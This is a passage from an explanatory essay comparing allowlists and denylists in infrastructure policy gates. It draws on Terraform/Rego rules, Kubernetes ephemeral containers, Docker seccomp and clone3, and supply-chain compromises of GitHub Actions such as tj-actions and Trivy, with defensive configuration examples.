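The last rule requires storage buckets to be defined inside modules. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the plan omits the module address only for resources in the top-level files, so a missing address shows that an engineer wrote the bucket there directly. This rule accepts any module, so the module rule must reject unapproved ones.

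Harness' *module-governance*, a page of sample policies from a company that sells software-delivery tools, has similar rules for module sources, module versions and sensitive resource types. Its source rule exempts local modules, which are folders in the engineer's own project. An engineer could put a sensitive resource in a new local folder, call the folder as a module and satisfy the rules on sources and sensitive types without using anything the company had reviewed. The exemption is convenient for ordinary resources, but a company that wants reviewed modules for sensitive ones has to remove it for those resources.

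An allowlist can let a change through when the field it checks is missing. Harness's version rule accepts only versions 2.2.0 and 2.3.0 of an encryption module, and its error message includes the version that the engineer requested. If the engineer doesn't specify a version, the plan has no version field, so Rego can't build the message. A Rego rule that contains an undefined value produces no result, so the list of violations stays empty, the plan passes, and Terraform can download the newest release.

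Acme's policy avoids this by using `object.get` to substitute an empty string for a missing field. The empty string isn't on the list, so the gate refuses the module. This also helps if a field's name isn't the one the author expected. HashiCorp's description of the plan format calls the module's source `resolved_source`, while Harness's code and Acme's read `source`. If a plan contained only `resolved_source`, Acme's rule would refuse every module and somebody would notice on the first run, whereas Harness's rule on sources would pass every module and the mistake might go unnoticed for months.

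One of HashiCorp's own samples blocks some databases it should allow and allows some it should block. HashiCorp describes it as keeping databases to 128 GB or less, but the code rejects any size other than exactly 128 GB, so it would refuse a database of 64 GB. The code also checks a database only if the plan creates it, updates it or leaves it unchanged. Terraform records a replacement as a deletion plus a creation, which isn't one of those three cases, so a plan that replaced a small database with one of 500 GB would pass. The sample uses an imaginary cloud provider and exists only to teach the syntax, but its errors matter because people copy samples.

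Older samples from Harness and HashiCorp also use `deny[msg]`, which Open Policy Agent has not accepted by default since version 1.0. HashiCorp's *OPA Policy Evaluations Fail With Errors* tells customers to change it to `deny contains msg if`, as in Acme's policy, or to stay on an older version for now.

### Five changes at three gates

Suppose Acme is deciding between an allowlist made of the three rules above and a denylist with a single rule against public storage:

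```rego
deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    r.change.after.acl in {"public-read", "public-read-write"}
    msg := sprintf("%s: public access", [r.address])
}
```

In one week, Acme's gate receives five proposed changes:

- **Approved module:** a private bucket for invoices, built with version 2.3.0 of Acme's bucket module.
- **Public bucket:** a bucket of customer records that an engineer writes directly, with access set to "public-read".
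- **Risky parameter:** a bucket of customer records built with the approved module, but with the module's access parameter set to "public-read".
- **Harmless new type:** a dashboard for error counts, of a type that the cloud provider introduced last month.
- **Harmful new type:** a "data share", also introduced last month, which publishes customer records at an open web address.

A third gate applies both lists and passes a change only if neither objects.

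| Proposed change | Denylist | Allowlist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved module | pass | pass | pass |
| Public bucket | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Risky parameter | refuse | pass (**false pass**) | refuse |
| Harmless new type | pass | refuse (**false block**) | refuse (**false block**) |
| Harmful new type | pass (**false pass**) | refuse | refuse |
| **False passes** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **False blocks** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

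The denylist blocks the public bucket because of its access setting. The allowlist blocks it because the engineer didn't use a module, so it would have blocked the bucket even if it had been private.

The allowlist passes the risky parameter because it checks the module's name and version but not the values an engineer gives the module. The denylist catches the parameter because Terraform's list of resource changes includes resources inside modules. A denylist that read only the top-level resources, as Harness's rule on sensitive types does, would have missed it.

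Having both lists doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose Acme's module had a different parameter, which opened a bucket by attaching a policy that lets anyone read it. The denylist checks only the `acl` setting, so all three gates would pass the change. The denylist would have two false passes, and the allowlist and the combined gate would have one each. The denylist would also miss a public `acl` value that Terraform determines only at the apply step, because the plan omits unknown values. A rule that required the setting to be "private" and treated a missing value as a violation would refuse that change.

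A gate that applies both lists passes an action only if each list would pass it alone. It therefore has at most as many false passes as either list alone, and at least as many false blocks. At Acme, adding the denylist removes one false pass and adds no false blocks, because the denylist blocks no harmless actions.

The totals also depend on which changes arrive. Acme received one harmless new type and one harmful one. If it had received nine harmless types and one harmful one, the denylist would still have had one false pass and no false blocks, while the combined gate would have had no false passes and nine false blocks. These counts don't measure how bad each error is, so they can't be used to decide whether delaying nine dashboards is worse than publishing one set of customer records.

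## What happened when the platform added something new?

Acme's dashboard and data share were new resource types, which a list of types can catch. But platforms also add fields to types a company has already approved, move settings, and replace old operations with new ones. Three such changes, in 2021 and 2022, caused problems for existing rules.

### A third list of containers in Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs applications in containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need and isolated from the rest of the machine. It groups related containers into a Pod. A Pod's description used to have two lists of containers: `containers` for the application itself and `initContainers` for jobs that run before it starts.

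Engineers often can't install even basic tools in a well-secured container, which makes it hard to debug. Kubernetes therefore introduced ephemeral containers, which are temporary containers that an engineer can attach to a running Pod with whatever tools the job needs. They go in a third list, `ephemeralContainers`.

While cloud providers were rolling out Kubernetes 1.23, Laine, an engineer at Xenit, examined how existing rules handled the third list. Many companies forbid "privileged" containers, which have wide powers over the machine they run on. Gatekeeper, a Kubernetes gate built on Open Policy Agent, has a library of ready-made rules that includes this one, but they checked only the two old lists. The gate would refuse a privileged container in either of those lists but allow the same container in the third.

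Gatekeeper's developers could close the gap by editing the library, but every company then had to install the new rules. Kyverno, a rival gate, needed a new version of the program as well as new rules. Pod Security Policies, the oldest gate, was built into Kubernetes, and its developers had already stopped adding features to it. It allowed any security settings in an ephemeral container, so Laine told anyone who relied on it alone not to upgrade to Kubernetes 1.23. Companies also had to find and edit any rules they had written themselves.

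The same gap affected allowlists, where it is more surprising than in a denylist such as a rule against privileged containers. The Kubernetes plug-in ImagePolicyWebhook restricts which images (the packaged files from which containers start) people may run. Zhang (2023), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2727*, announced that users might be able to run restricted images in ephemeral containers. Even if a company had approved only five images, the restriction would not have covered those containers.

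The Kubernetes team released the fix in June 2023, about a year and a half after version 1.23 came out. It rated the flaw's severity as medium, assuming that anyone exploiting it would already need high privileges. The relevant requests were in Kubernetes's audit logs, so a company that kept its logs could check them for past misuse.

Roles handled the same feature much better. A Kubernetes role lists the operations its holders may perform, and attaching an ephemeral container is a separate operation, `pods/ephemeralcontainers`. The five entries in Laine's sample role cover Pods and four operations on them, but not this one. Its holders can create Pods but can't attach ephemeral containers until an administrator adds the entry. This restriction applies even if the administrator has never heard of the feature.

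That protection may not last. An engineer will eventually ask for the debugging tool, and an administrator who adds the entry without checking the Pod rules will open the gap. Laine concedes that an ephemeral container can't mount the machine's own directories, which limits the damage, but adds that an attacker can use a privileged container to gain further powers in other ways. Neither Laine nor Zhang reports an attack that used the gap.

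Alauda's *Image Registry Validation Policy* has a quick-start example headed "Block All Except Company Registry", but its rule checks only images listed under `containers`. Anyone who copies it will leave the images of init containers and ephemeral containers unchecked.

Docker Desktop, which runs containers on a developer's own computer, had a very similar gap until 2026. Its stricter mode stops containers from reaching the channel that controls Docker unless an administrator allows it. According to GCVE (2026), a public database of vulnerabilities, the gate inspected only one of the two fields that can request this access, and one command-line option used the other. The flaw affected every version from 4.41.0 until Docker fixed it in 4.59.0, and Docker rated its severity 8.8 out of 10. An outside researcher found it, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA had no record of anyone exploiting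 it when the entry appeared.

### Terraform moves the bucket settings

In February 2022 HashiCorp released version 4.0 of the provider that connects Terraform to AWS. Until then engineers had described a storage bucket and most of its settings in a single block, `aws_s3_bucket`. HashiCorp's *Terraform AWS Provider 4.0 Refactors S3 Bucket Resource* explains that the block had grown hard to manage and that users had asked for years to have it split up. Version 4.0 made many of its settings read-only and moved them to separate resources:

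```hcl
# Version 3
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
  acl = "public-read"
}

# Version 4
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "invoices" {
}

resource "aws_s3_bucket_acl" "invoices" {
  bucket = aws_s3_bucket.invoices.id
  acl    = "public-read"
}
```

Both versions configure a public AWS bucket, but a rule that checks for the access setting inside `aws_s3_bucket` will detect it only in the first.

Rules that require a particular setting gave false alarms. Lightrun's *Support AWS provider version 4.0.0* reproduces a bug report about Checkov, an open-source scanner for infrastructure code. A user had written a bucket in the new style, with encryption, versioning and a customer-managed key, and Checkov's checks for all three failed. A maintainer promised in mid-February to work on the problem, and by 11 April had shown the encryption check passing on new-style code.

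In at least some cases, rules that prohibit a setting stopped producing warnings. Snyk's *Terraform AWS Provider support* describes how its scanner handles a bucket that anyone can read and write. The scanner reports the bucket if it is written in the old style, or if it is written in the new style with both resources in the same file. If the resources are in separate files, the scanner can't link them, and the user may get no warning or a false one. Snyk suggests putting both resources in one file for now.

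This is weaker evidence than the Checkov report, since it comes from one company and concerns one way of arranging files. It also describes a scanner that Snyk had at least partly adapted to the new style. An unadapted rule would have done worse, because it would have found no `acl` in the old block. Aqua Security's *S3 Buckets not publicly accessible through ACL*, the page for a similar rule in the scanner Trivy, now gives examples in both styles.

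Given Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about detection, we would expect this imbalance in the evidence, so the shortage of complaints about rules that stopped triggering doesn't show that few rules did.

Suppose a company had written four rules before version 4.0, and an engineer now proposes two encrypted buckets in the new style, one private and one public:

| Rule | Private bucket | Public bucket |
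|---|---|---|
| `aws_s3_bucket` must contain encryption settings | refuse (**false block**) | refuse, for the wrong reason |
| `aws_s3_bucket` must not contain a public `acl` | pass | pass (**false pass**) |
| The plan may contain only listed resource types | refuse (**false block**) | refuse |
| No resource of any type may have a public `acl` | pass | refuse |

The last rule, Acme's denylist, is the only one that gets both buckets right. It still worked after the dangerous setting moved to a new resource because it checks for that setting wherever it occurs, and because HashiCorp happened to keep the name `acl`. HashiCorp renamed another setting, `lifecycle_rule`, which can delete old files automatically, to `rule` in its new resource. A similar denylist that looked for the old name would have missed it.

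Companies could at least choose when to upgrade. HashiCorp recommended that they pin an earlier version of the provider, so that Terraform would keep using it, and preview the new one in a test environment. A preview with well-written code would have revealed the false alarms. To find the rules that failed silently, a company would also have had to include a bucket that its rules should reject.

### A new system call under Docker's allowlist

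Programs make system calls to ask the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things such as open a file. Docker uses seccomp, a Linux feature that checks each call against a filter, to restrict which calls a container can make. Docker's documentation describes the default filter as an allowlist, which blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. In a 2020 talk, *Seccomp What Can It Do For You*, Cormack explained that Docker chose an allowlist so that the filter would block new calls.

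Most programs make system calls through functions in a C library, usually glibc, and the library's code determines which call is used. *The inherent fragility of seccomp()* (Corbet, 2017) describes how glibc 2.26 changed its function for opening files to use `openat`, a more general call, instead of `open`, which it had always used before. Ordinary programs were unaffected, but the change broke a demonstration program by Michael Kerrisk, who maintains the Linux manual pages, because its filter blocked `open` and the library no longer used that call.

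Allowlists failed in the opposite way, by blocking legitimate calls. The Tor Project, which makes anonymity software, had a filter that expected `open` for one of the files its program reads. With the new library, the program crashed on the first file it opened after the filter came on. Replying to sasha (2017) in *openat() was available before*, another reader described such a program as "not vulnerable, but also not usable". The filter for the screen locker in KDE, a Linux desktop, had the same omission, which Vogt fixed after an automated test failed.

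Kerrisk asked glibc's developers to keep filters in mind. Florian Weimer, one of those developers, disagreed. He wanted changes that affect filters to happen as often as possible, to remind people that Linux's parts are developed separately and that filters can't rely on their inner workings.

In 2021 glibc 2.34 began using a new call, `clone3`, to start threads, which let a program do several things at once. Its developers had provided for older kernels that lacked the call:

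1. The library tries `clone3`.
2. If the kernel returns the error "not implemented" (ENOSYS), the library uses the older call `clone`.
3. If the kernel returns any other error, the library reports that it couldn't start the thread.

Docker's filter didn't list `clone3`, and on many systems it returned "not permitted" (EPERM) for that call. The library therefore gave up on starting the thread, although the filter would have allowed it to use `clone` instead.

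The failure was immediate but confusing. In an example from akihirosuda's *clone3-workaround*, installing a program in a container running Fedora 35, a version of Linux, fails with the message "Couldn't resolve host name". Anyone who saw that would probably check the network first. The real cause, a thread that failed to start, appears only in brackets at the end of the line.

#### How approving one call changed the reply to another

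This wasn't the first such failure. Vorel (2021), in *[RFC PATCH] Linux*, had reported that February that the previous version of glibc broke containers by using another new call, `faccessat2`. By then the developers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, had written a rule to prevent it. Linux numbers its system calls roughly in the order it adds them. If h is the highest number in the filter, runc handles an unlisted call n as follows:

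- if n > h, the call is probably newer than the filter, so return "not implemented";
- if n < h, the filter's author probably left it out on purpose, so return "not permitted".

In January 2021, Docker's developers added several newer calls to the filter, including `close_range` (436) and `epoll_pwait2` (441). Because the highest call number in the filter was now 441, runc treated the omission of `clone3` (435) as deliberate. In *RFC*, a discussion among glibc's developers that July, Weimer suspected that this update had broken `clone3`, even though those two calls were harmless and unrelated to it.

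The result also varied from machine to machine. runc uses a separate library to convert call names into numbers, and it ignores any name that the installed version doesn't recognise. A commenter on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, pointed out that updating this library could therefore change the error for other calls from "not implemented" to "not permitted". Weimer couldn't reproduce the fault with Ubuntu's own version of Docker, but users of Microsoft's build services, GitHub Actions and Azure DevOps, were reporting it. markus (2021), in *glibc with clone3 in the CentOS 9 buildroot*, found that Docker and its competitor Podman failed on CentOS 7.

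#### The fix

Docker couldn't simply approve `clone3`. Programs also use `clone` to create namespaces, which are separate views of the machine's resources, and Docker wants to prevent that in ordinary containers. Docker's filter detects these calls by reading the flags passed to `clone`. `clone3` puts the flags in a block of memory that seccomp can't read, so approving it would have let ordinary containers create namespaces too.

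Daniel Berrangé, an engineer who found runc's rule hard to follow, instead proposed an explicit entry that returns "not implemented" for `clone3`. As GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp* explains, glibc then falls back to `clone`, and the filter can read the flags again. Docker's filter still refused `clone3` in ordinary containers, but the programs in them worked. The fix reached users in Docker 20.10.10 that October. In *seccomp*, Berrangé made the same change to QEMU, which runs virtual machines, and noted that the change might need revisiting if a future type of computer offered only `clone3`.

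Many people didn't wait. Weimer repaired one failing test by switching off seccomp for its container. Other developers ran their containers in privileged mode, which removes far more protection than approving `clone3` would have. As with the file permissions that Shen and colleagues studied, people who were wrongly blocked opened up far more access than they needed. Cormack had observed in 2020 that users also "just disable seccomp" when the filter slows their programs, instead of working to make it faster.

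### Scoring the errors

The three changes produced both kinds of error, and the yardstick for graceful failure separates them quite clearly:

| Error | Visibility | Size of harm | Reversibility | Other work | Cost of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod rules pass ephemeral containers unchecked | poor, though logs exist | possibly control of a machine | poor once someone has misused it | continues | new rules at each company, or a new Kubernetes version |
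| Roles refuse ephemeral containers | immediate | slower debugging | full | continues | one entry in a role |
| Scanner flags encrypted buckets | immediate | delay | full | stops where the scanner is a gate | up to two months' wait |
| Scanner misses public buckets | poor | possibly exposed data | none once someone has copied it | continues | rearranging files |
| Docker returns "not permitted" for `clone3` | immediate but misleading | programs fail | full, unless people remove the filter | stops | about three months' wait |

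The only advantage of the false passes was that other work could continue. The false blocks were all visible and reversible, but they ranged from a minor nuisance to an outage, depending on whether the new feature was an optional addition or replaced something already in use. Ephemeral containers were an addition, so refusing them affected only the engineers who wanted them. `clone3` replaced something that nearly every program needs, and programs began using it as soon as somebody updated the library. The new bucket resources were also a replacement. An allowlist can therefore refuse an optional new feature with little disruption, but refusing a replacement can stop work that the company approved long ago.

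### A default for every level

The Pod rules and Docker Desktop's gate failed because they checked only the fields their authors knew about. Even with a complete list of approved images, an administrator would have had the same kind of gap as with a denylist, because images in any other field went unchecked.

Suppose a proposed change is of kind k and sets each field f to a value v_f. A gate that refuses everything unlisted has to check three things:

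- k is an approved kind;
- every field f in the change is approved for that kind;
- every value v_f is approved for that field.

Most rules replace the second and third checks with a narrower one that covers only the values of a fixed set of fields. Any other field passes, whatever its value. In the rules Laine examined, the set contained `containers` and `initContainers`, so the third list passed no matter how strict the rules were about the first two.

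The full check would require somebody to approve each of a Pod's dozens of possible fields. If an upgrade began adding a new field to every Pod automatically, the gate would refuse every Pod until someone approved that field. The result would be an outage much like the one with `clone3`, instead of a hidden gap. Searching the whole description for only the relevant entries takes less work. A rule that finds every `image` entry, at any depth, would have covered ephemeral containers without mentioning them.

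A filter also needs a default for the values passed to an allowed action. In 2026, Docker's filter let programs create network sockets and similar channels, whose type is set by a value called the address family. For that value the filter was a denylist with one entry, so it allowed every other family. In April researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a serious flaw in the Linux kernel that a program could reach through an allowed family that gives access to the kernel's encryption functions. An allowlist of the few families that containers normally use would probably have excluded that family.

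Docker (2026) describes two attempts to close the gap. Version 29.4.2 added the family to the denylist and blocked `socketcall`, an older call that can create the same channels but holds its details in memory that seccomp can't read. Blocking `socketcall` broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including some that run games. Version 29.4.3 allowed it again and added a check by AppArmor or SELinux. These Linux security systems act when the kernel creates the channel, so they can check the family whichever call the program used. On machines without either system, only a kernel update closes the gap fully.

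The filter couldn't inspect the details of either `clone3` or `socketcall`. Blocking `clone3` worked because glibc could use another call that the filter could inspect. On 32-bit systems, older versions of glibc and programs written in Go had no alternative to `socketcall`. So before a company refuses everything its gate can't inspect, it should find out whether the people and programs affected have an alternative.

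The OpenBSD operating system avoids some of these problems with its `pledge` function, which Corbet compares with seccomp. A program declares that it needs a broad ability, such as basic file reading and writing, and OpenBSD's developers decide which calls that covers. This allows far fewer distinctions than seccomp, but a library change is much less likely to break the program. A company can apply the same idea to cloud changes with a rule such as "no public storage", as long as somebody tracks all the settings that make storage public.

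### Forbidden or unknown?

Refusing `clone3` caused an outage with one error code and no trouble with another. *seccomp filter should return ENOSYS for unknown syscalls*, a long GitHub discussion among container developers, explains why. An allowlist refuses some calls because its author considered and rejected them, and others because they didn't exist when the author wrote it. Docker's filter returned "not permitted" in both cases.

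Cormack, the Docker engineer, suggested in that discussion that a denylist might make more sense, even though it would let new calls through. Other developers replied that refusing new calls was reasonable and that only the error was wrong. They argued that a filter returning "not implemented" behaves like an older kernel, which programs can already handle.

Szabolcs Nagy, another participant in the glibc discussion, favoured the simpler option of returning "not implemented" for everything off the list unless a filter's author had asked for a different error. Aleksa Sarai, who works on runc, answered that people had written existing filters assuming that a call missing from the list would return "not permitted", and that changing the error for calls they had deliberately blocked wasn't workable.

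runc had to guess because an allowlist doesn't contain the information it needed. Let Y be the approved items and R all the items that somebody has reviewed. The forbidden items are those in R but not in Y, and the unknown items are those outside R. A list that records only Y can't tell them apart. runc assumed that R included every call up to the highest number in Y, and `clone3` was an exception. The original proposal in the GitHub discussion was to have authors state the highest number they knew about, which would at least have replaced the guess with a fact.

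juliank (2017), in *The inherent fragility of seccomp()*, a reader's comment on Corbet's article, had proposed something close to this for the program that downloads software on Debian, a version of Linux. The author would keep a list of all the calls that somebody had reviewed, and an automated check would report any new ones. The filter would return "not implemented" for a new call until somebody had reviewed it. For calls that a person had reviewed and rejected, juliank preferred to stop the program, since some programs don't check for errors properly and a crash is easier to trace.

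Another reader objected that some calls have no fallback. The call `getpid`, which returns a program's ID number, never fails on a normal system, so programmers don't check for an error. If a filter refuses the call, the program may carry on with a meaningless number. Returning "not implemented" therefore works well only when the program checks for the error and has another way to do the job.

A gate on infrastructure can make the same distinction in its messages. Acme's rule on resource types gives the message "type not approved" in every case. The company could replace it with two rules:

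```rego
rejected_types := {"aws_iam_access_key"}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    r.type in rejected_types
    msg := sprintf("%s: forbidden, use temporary keys", [r.address])
}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    not r.type in approved_types
    not r.type in rejected_types
    msg := sprintf("%s: not reviewed, ask the platform team", [r.address])
}
```

As long as no type is on both lists, these rules refuse the same plans as before. But an engineer who proposes a permanent access key now learns that asking for approval is pointless and what to use instead. An engineer who proposes last month's new dashboard learns that nobody has considered it yet and whom to ask. AWS's distinction between explicit and implicit denials provides similar information, if the person who receives the error can see which kind it was.

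The second list also has to keep up with the platform. A writer to a mailing list of openSUSE (2021), another version of Linux, complained that most projects with filters had considered only the calls then in use, and that some had left finished fixes for `clone3` unreleased for about six months. The participant on Launchpad suggested a tool that would print every call the filter implicitly refuses and report any change in that set. Terraform users could do something similar at each upgrade, because Terraform can print every type and field that a provider version supports. Comparing the new output with the old would have revealed `aws_s3_bucket_acl` before anyone used it.

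## How do allowlists fail?

An allowlist entry is a description, such as a name or a pattern, and a gate passes everything that fits it. The entry's author usually meant to approve only some of those things, and the others can cause harm. Acme approved version 2.3.0 of its bucket module so that engineers would build private buckets, but a public bucket of customer records also fit the entry. An entry can be too broad from the first day, or the set of things that fit it can grow while the entry stays the same.

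### Names whose content changes

Most allowlists approve software by name. For example, `alpine:3.19` names a container image, and "3.19" is its tag. Docker's *Building best practices* warns that a publisher can move a tag to a new image, so a company that approved `alpine:3.19` last year may now be running an image that didn't exist then.

A digest is a string that a hash function computes from the content itself, so changing a single byte of the image gives a different digest. Naming an artefact this way is called digest pinning:

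```dockerfile
# Tag only
FROM alpine:3.19

# Tag and digest (shortened here)
FROM alpine:3.19@sha256:13b7e62e...
```

Docker explains that with the second form, a build always uses the same image, even if the publisher replaces the tag. Terraform can likewise fetch a module from Git, the standard system for tracking code versions, by tag or by the hash of a commit (a saved state of the code). Acme's list approves its bucket module by version number, so it relies on nobody replacing the contents of version 2.3.0.

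The same choice arises in GitHub Actions, a service that tests, builds and releases software by following a file of steps called a workflow. A step can call an "action", a ready-made component that somebody else may maintain, and can identify it by tag or by commit hash. GitHub warns that a compromised action can reach every secret configured for the repository, such as the passwords and keys it uses to publish software.

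#### The tj-actions compromise

On 14 March 2025, an attacker added secret-leaking code to tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists the files a proposed change touches. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reported that all 361 tagged versions pointed to the malicious commit. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys, publishing tokens and private encryption keys among the secrets at risk. An allowlist of names and versions would have passed the malicious code, because the name and version in each workflow had not changed.

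More than 23,000 repositories used the action, according to OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*, an entry in a vulnerability database. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran the affected workflow during the attack and only 218 leaked secrets. SecurityWeek noted that most of the secrets were tokens that expire when a workflow finishes.

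Workflows pinned to an earlier commit kept running the old code. According to Endor Labs, some of the 396 repositories that ran the workflow and leaked nothing had pinned the action, while others had run it before the attacker moved the tags. SC Media attributed their escape to best practice. The counts show that pinning worked, but not how many repositories it protected.

The attacker had reached tj-actions through the same weakness. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces the attack to reviewdog/action-setup, an action whose tag the attacker had moved. The tj-actions project's own workflow used a second action that depended on it. More than 3,000 other actions use reviewdog/action-setup directly, and SecurityWeek reports that Palo Alto Networks counted nearly 160,000 dependents at the third level.

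#### A digest that covers too little

A year later an attacker did much the same to Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action on 19 March 2026, and all seven tags of a companion action. The real scan still ran after the malicious code, so users saw the output they expected. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* puts the exposure at about 12 hours for trivy-action and 4 for its companion.

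This time pinning didn't protect everyone who used it. GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* counts users as affected if they had pinned trivy-action to a commit from before 9 April 2025, because those older versions called another action by tag instead of pinning it. The users' pin kept trivy-action's own code from changing, but it didn't cover the other action.

An allowlist that identifies approved code by its hash can still let unapproved code run if the approved code refers to other code by tag. The hash fixes the tag's name but not the code it points to, and the workflow runs whatever the tag points to when it runs. For the hash to cover everything that runs, the approved code must refer to other code only by hash, and so must the code it refers to, down to the last level.

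Attackers have kept using tags. Stéphane Robert, who writes a blog on software delivery, describes a May 2026 compromise of the action issues-helper in which the attacker took over every tag. He tells readers not to pin the action to a hash copied from a tag, since that would pin the malicious version. Zanki (2026) reports in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* that two compromised actions came back into service that September with their malicious tags still in place.

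#### What GitHub changed

Five months after the tj-actions attack, GitHub (2025) let administrators require full commit hashes, so that a workflow fails if it calls an unpinned action. GitHub also added a denylist to its allowlist. Administrators can block an action or a version by adding an entry that begins with "!", which overrides any approval. Unlike the hash requirement, the denylist helps only after somebody has discovered a compromise.

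GitHub took longer to address nested actions, which are actions used inside other actions. A week after the Trivy attack, GitHub (2026) published a plan for lockfiles that would make nested actions visible. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including nested ones. GitHub (2026) began a public preview on 14 October and made lockfiles generally available two weeks later. Engineers can keep readable tags in their workflows while GitHub runs the recorded commits, and administrators can make lockfiles compulsory.

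GitHub has also introduced immutable releases, whose tags nobody can move or delete. The Trivy case suggests that this can also protect malicious code, because locking a tag preserves whatever it points to at that moment. Aqua Security saw "Immutable" badges beside the malicious tags and thinks the attacker may have published immutable releases after moving them, which would have locked in the bad code. Aqua's account of the one tag that escaped is not fully consistent. It credits immutability with saving the tag, but elsewhere explains that the tag already pointed to the code the attacker was building on.

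### What pinning costs

Few projects pin actions to a commit hash. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) examined 382 workflows and found that 6.3% used a commit hash for at least one action, while 93.7% used tags. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) reports a trend towards more precise pinning, but still a lot of room for improvement.

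Part of the reason is labour. Semgrep's *Speedrunrunning SHA pinning for GitHub Actions org-wide* (2026) is an engineer's account of pinning every action at a company that makes code scanners. The work took about 80 proposed changes over a couple of days before the engineer could enforce pinning across some 350 repositories. That seems a modest amount of work for one company, but somebody then has to keep the hashes current.

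The larger problem is missed security fixes. Docker's guidance points out that anyone who pins an image opts out of automatic security fixes. Workflows are slow to update even without pinning. *Beyond the YAML File* (2026) cites earlier research in which most workflows used outdated releases, typically at least seven months behind the latest. A workflow pinned to the hash of a bad commit also keeps using that commit until someone changes the hash. After the tj-actions attack, the maintainers repaired the tags, so people who used tags had nothing to change, but OSV told anyone pinned to the malicious commit to replace it by hand.

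| Event | Entry names a tag | Entry names a digest |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker moves the tag | malicious code runs | approved code runs |
| The publisher fixes a flaw and moves the tag | the fix arrives | the flaw stays until someone updates the entry |
| The publisher repairs a compromised tag | safe code returns | a pin to the bad version stays bad |
| Approved code calls other code by tag | exposed | exposed |

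Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot reduce the work by proposing new hashes automatically, but a company that accepts every proposal immediately gets malicious releases almost as fast as it would through a tag. A short wait helps. Aqua Security's paid product takes in new versions of open-source Trivy only after a delay and a security review, and the malicious release never reached it. Waiting three days would have avoided every exposure window in the March 2026 attack. However, it would also delay urgent fixes by three days, and it works only because other people run the new version first and notice problems.

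### Entries that are too broad

An allowlist entry can be too broad even if the things it approves never change. Wildcards, such as `ec2:*` in AWS's sample allowlist, are the familiar case, but prefixes carry a similar risk. If Acme approved every module source beginning with `app.terraform.io/acme`, the entry would also match sources from an unrelated organisation called "acme-labs". Ending the prefix with a slash would fix that, but the entry would still approve every module that anyone at Acme publishes in future.

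General-purpose tools are harder to deal with because their allowlist entries look specific. If one of the 30 programs on Ranum's computer was an interpreter, which runs scripts, allowlisting those programs also allowed every script the interpreter could run. Similarly, a cloud server usually accepts a start-up script, so a company that approves one type of server also approves whatever the script does within the server's permissions.

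The best-known measurement of over-broad allowlist entries comes from the web. A site can send the browser a Content Security Policy (CSP), which can list the places from which the site's pages may load scripts. The list is meant to stop cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a page to run the attacker's script. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016) searched about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 distinct policies across 1,680,867 hosts.

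Of the 15 domains that sites most often approved for scripts, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to get around the policy. As a result, 75.81% of the distinct policies had script allowlists that an attacker could bypass. When other mistakes are included, such as allowing any script written directly into the page, 94.68% of the policies meant to restrict scripts were ineffective.

A site owner who approved a large domain probably wanted one script from it, but the entry covered everything the domain hosted. These figures describe policies from ten years ago, but they are still good evidence of how allowlists fail, because the site owners had written real allowlists and the entries worked as written.

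MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers, now recommends approving scripts by nonce or hash instead of by location. A nonce is a new random value that the site generates for each page it sends and attaches to the scripts it means to include. An attacker who inserts a script can't predict the value, so the browser blocks the script. But a nonce doesn't restrict what an approved script contains, so if another company hosts the script and changes it, the browser runs the new version. A hash approves only the exact contents of a script, so it must be updated whenever the script changes.

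### Approved parts with free parameters

Acme's false pass with the bucket module had a different cause: engineers could choose its settings. Suppose the module has three parameters: access, with four possible values, and encryption and versioning, which are each on or off. A single entry on the allowlist then approves

4 × 2 × 2 = 16

kinds of bucket. If Acme permits only two access values and requires encryption, 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 kinds remain, few enough for someone to review each of them.

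Acme can write the limit on access into the module:

```hcl
variable "access" {
  type     = string
  default  = "private"
  nullable = false

  validation {
    condition     = contains(["private", "log-delivery-write"], var.access)
    error_message = "Access must be private or log-delivery-write."
  }
}
```

The second value lets AWS deliver log files to the bucket. The validation is an allowlist of values, and it is stricter than Acme's earlier denylist of two public settings. It rejects "authenticated-read", an AWS setting that the denylist would allow and that gives read access to anyone with an AWS account.

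The limit takes effect only in a new version of the module, say 2.4.0. As long as 2.3.0 stays on the allowlist, an engineer can keep using the version without the limit. But removing 2.3.0 would block all work in older projects until somebody updated them, because Acme's gate checks every module a plan calls, including those the plan leaves unchanged. Acme could instead have the gate check the finished bucket's settings, which would cover both versions.

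Some parameters accept too many possible values for a list to help. If a module lets engineers supply a whole access policy as text, there are endless ways to write one that opens the bucket. Acme would do better to remove the parameter and offer a few named choices. A parameter can also undo a pin. The Trivy advisory counts anyone as affected who had set the action's `version` parameter to "latest" while the malicious program was available, because the action then fetched it.

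### Lists that only grow

People ask for entries they need, and hardly anyone asks for the removal of an entry they don't. If A₀ is the set of changes the original list approves, and every edit adds something, then

A₀ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ …

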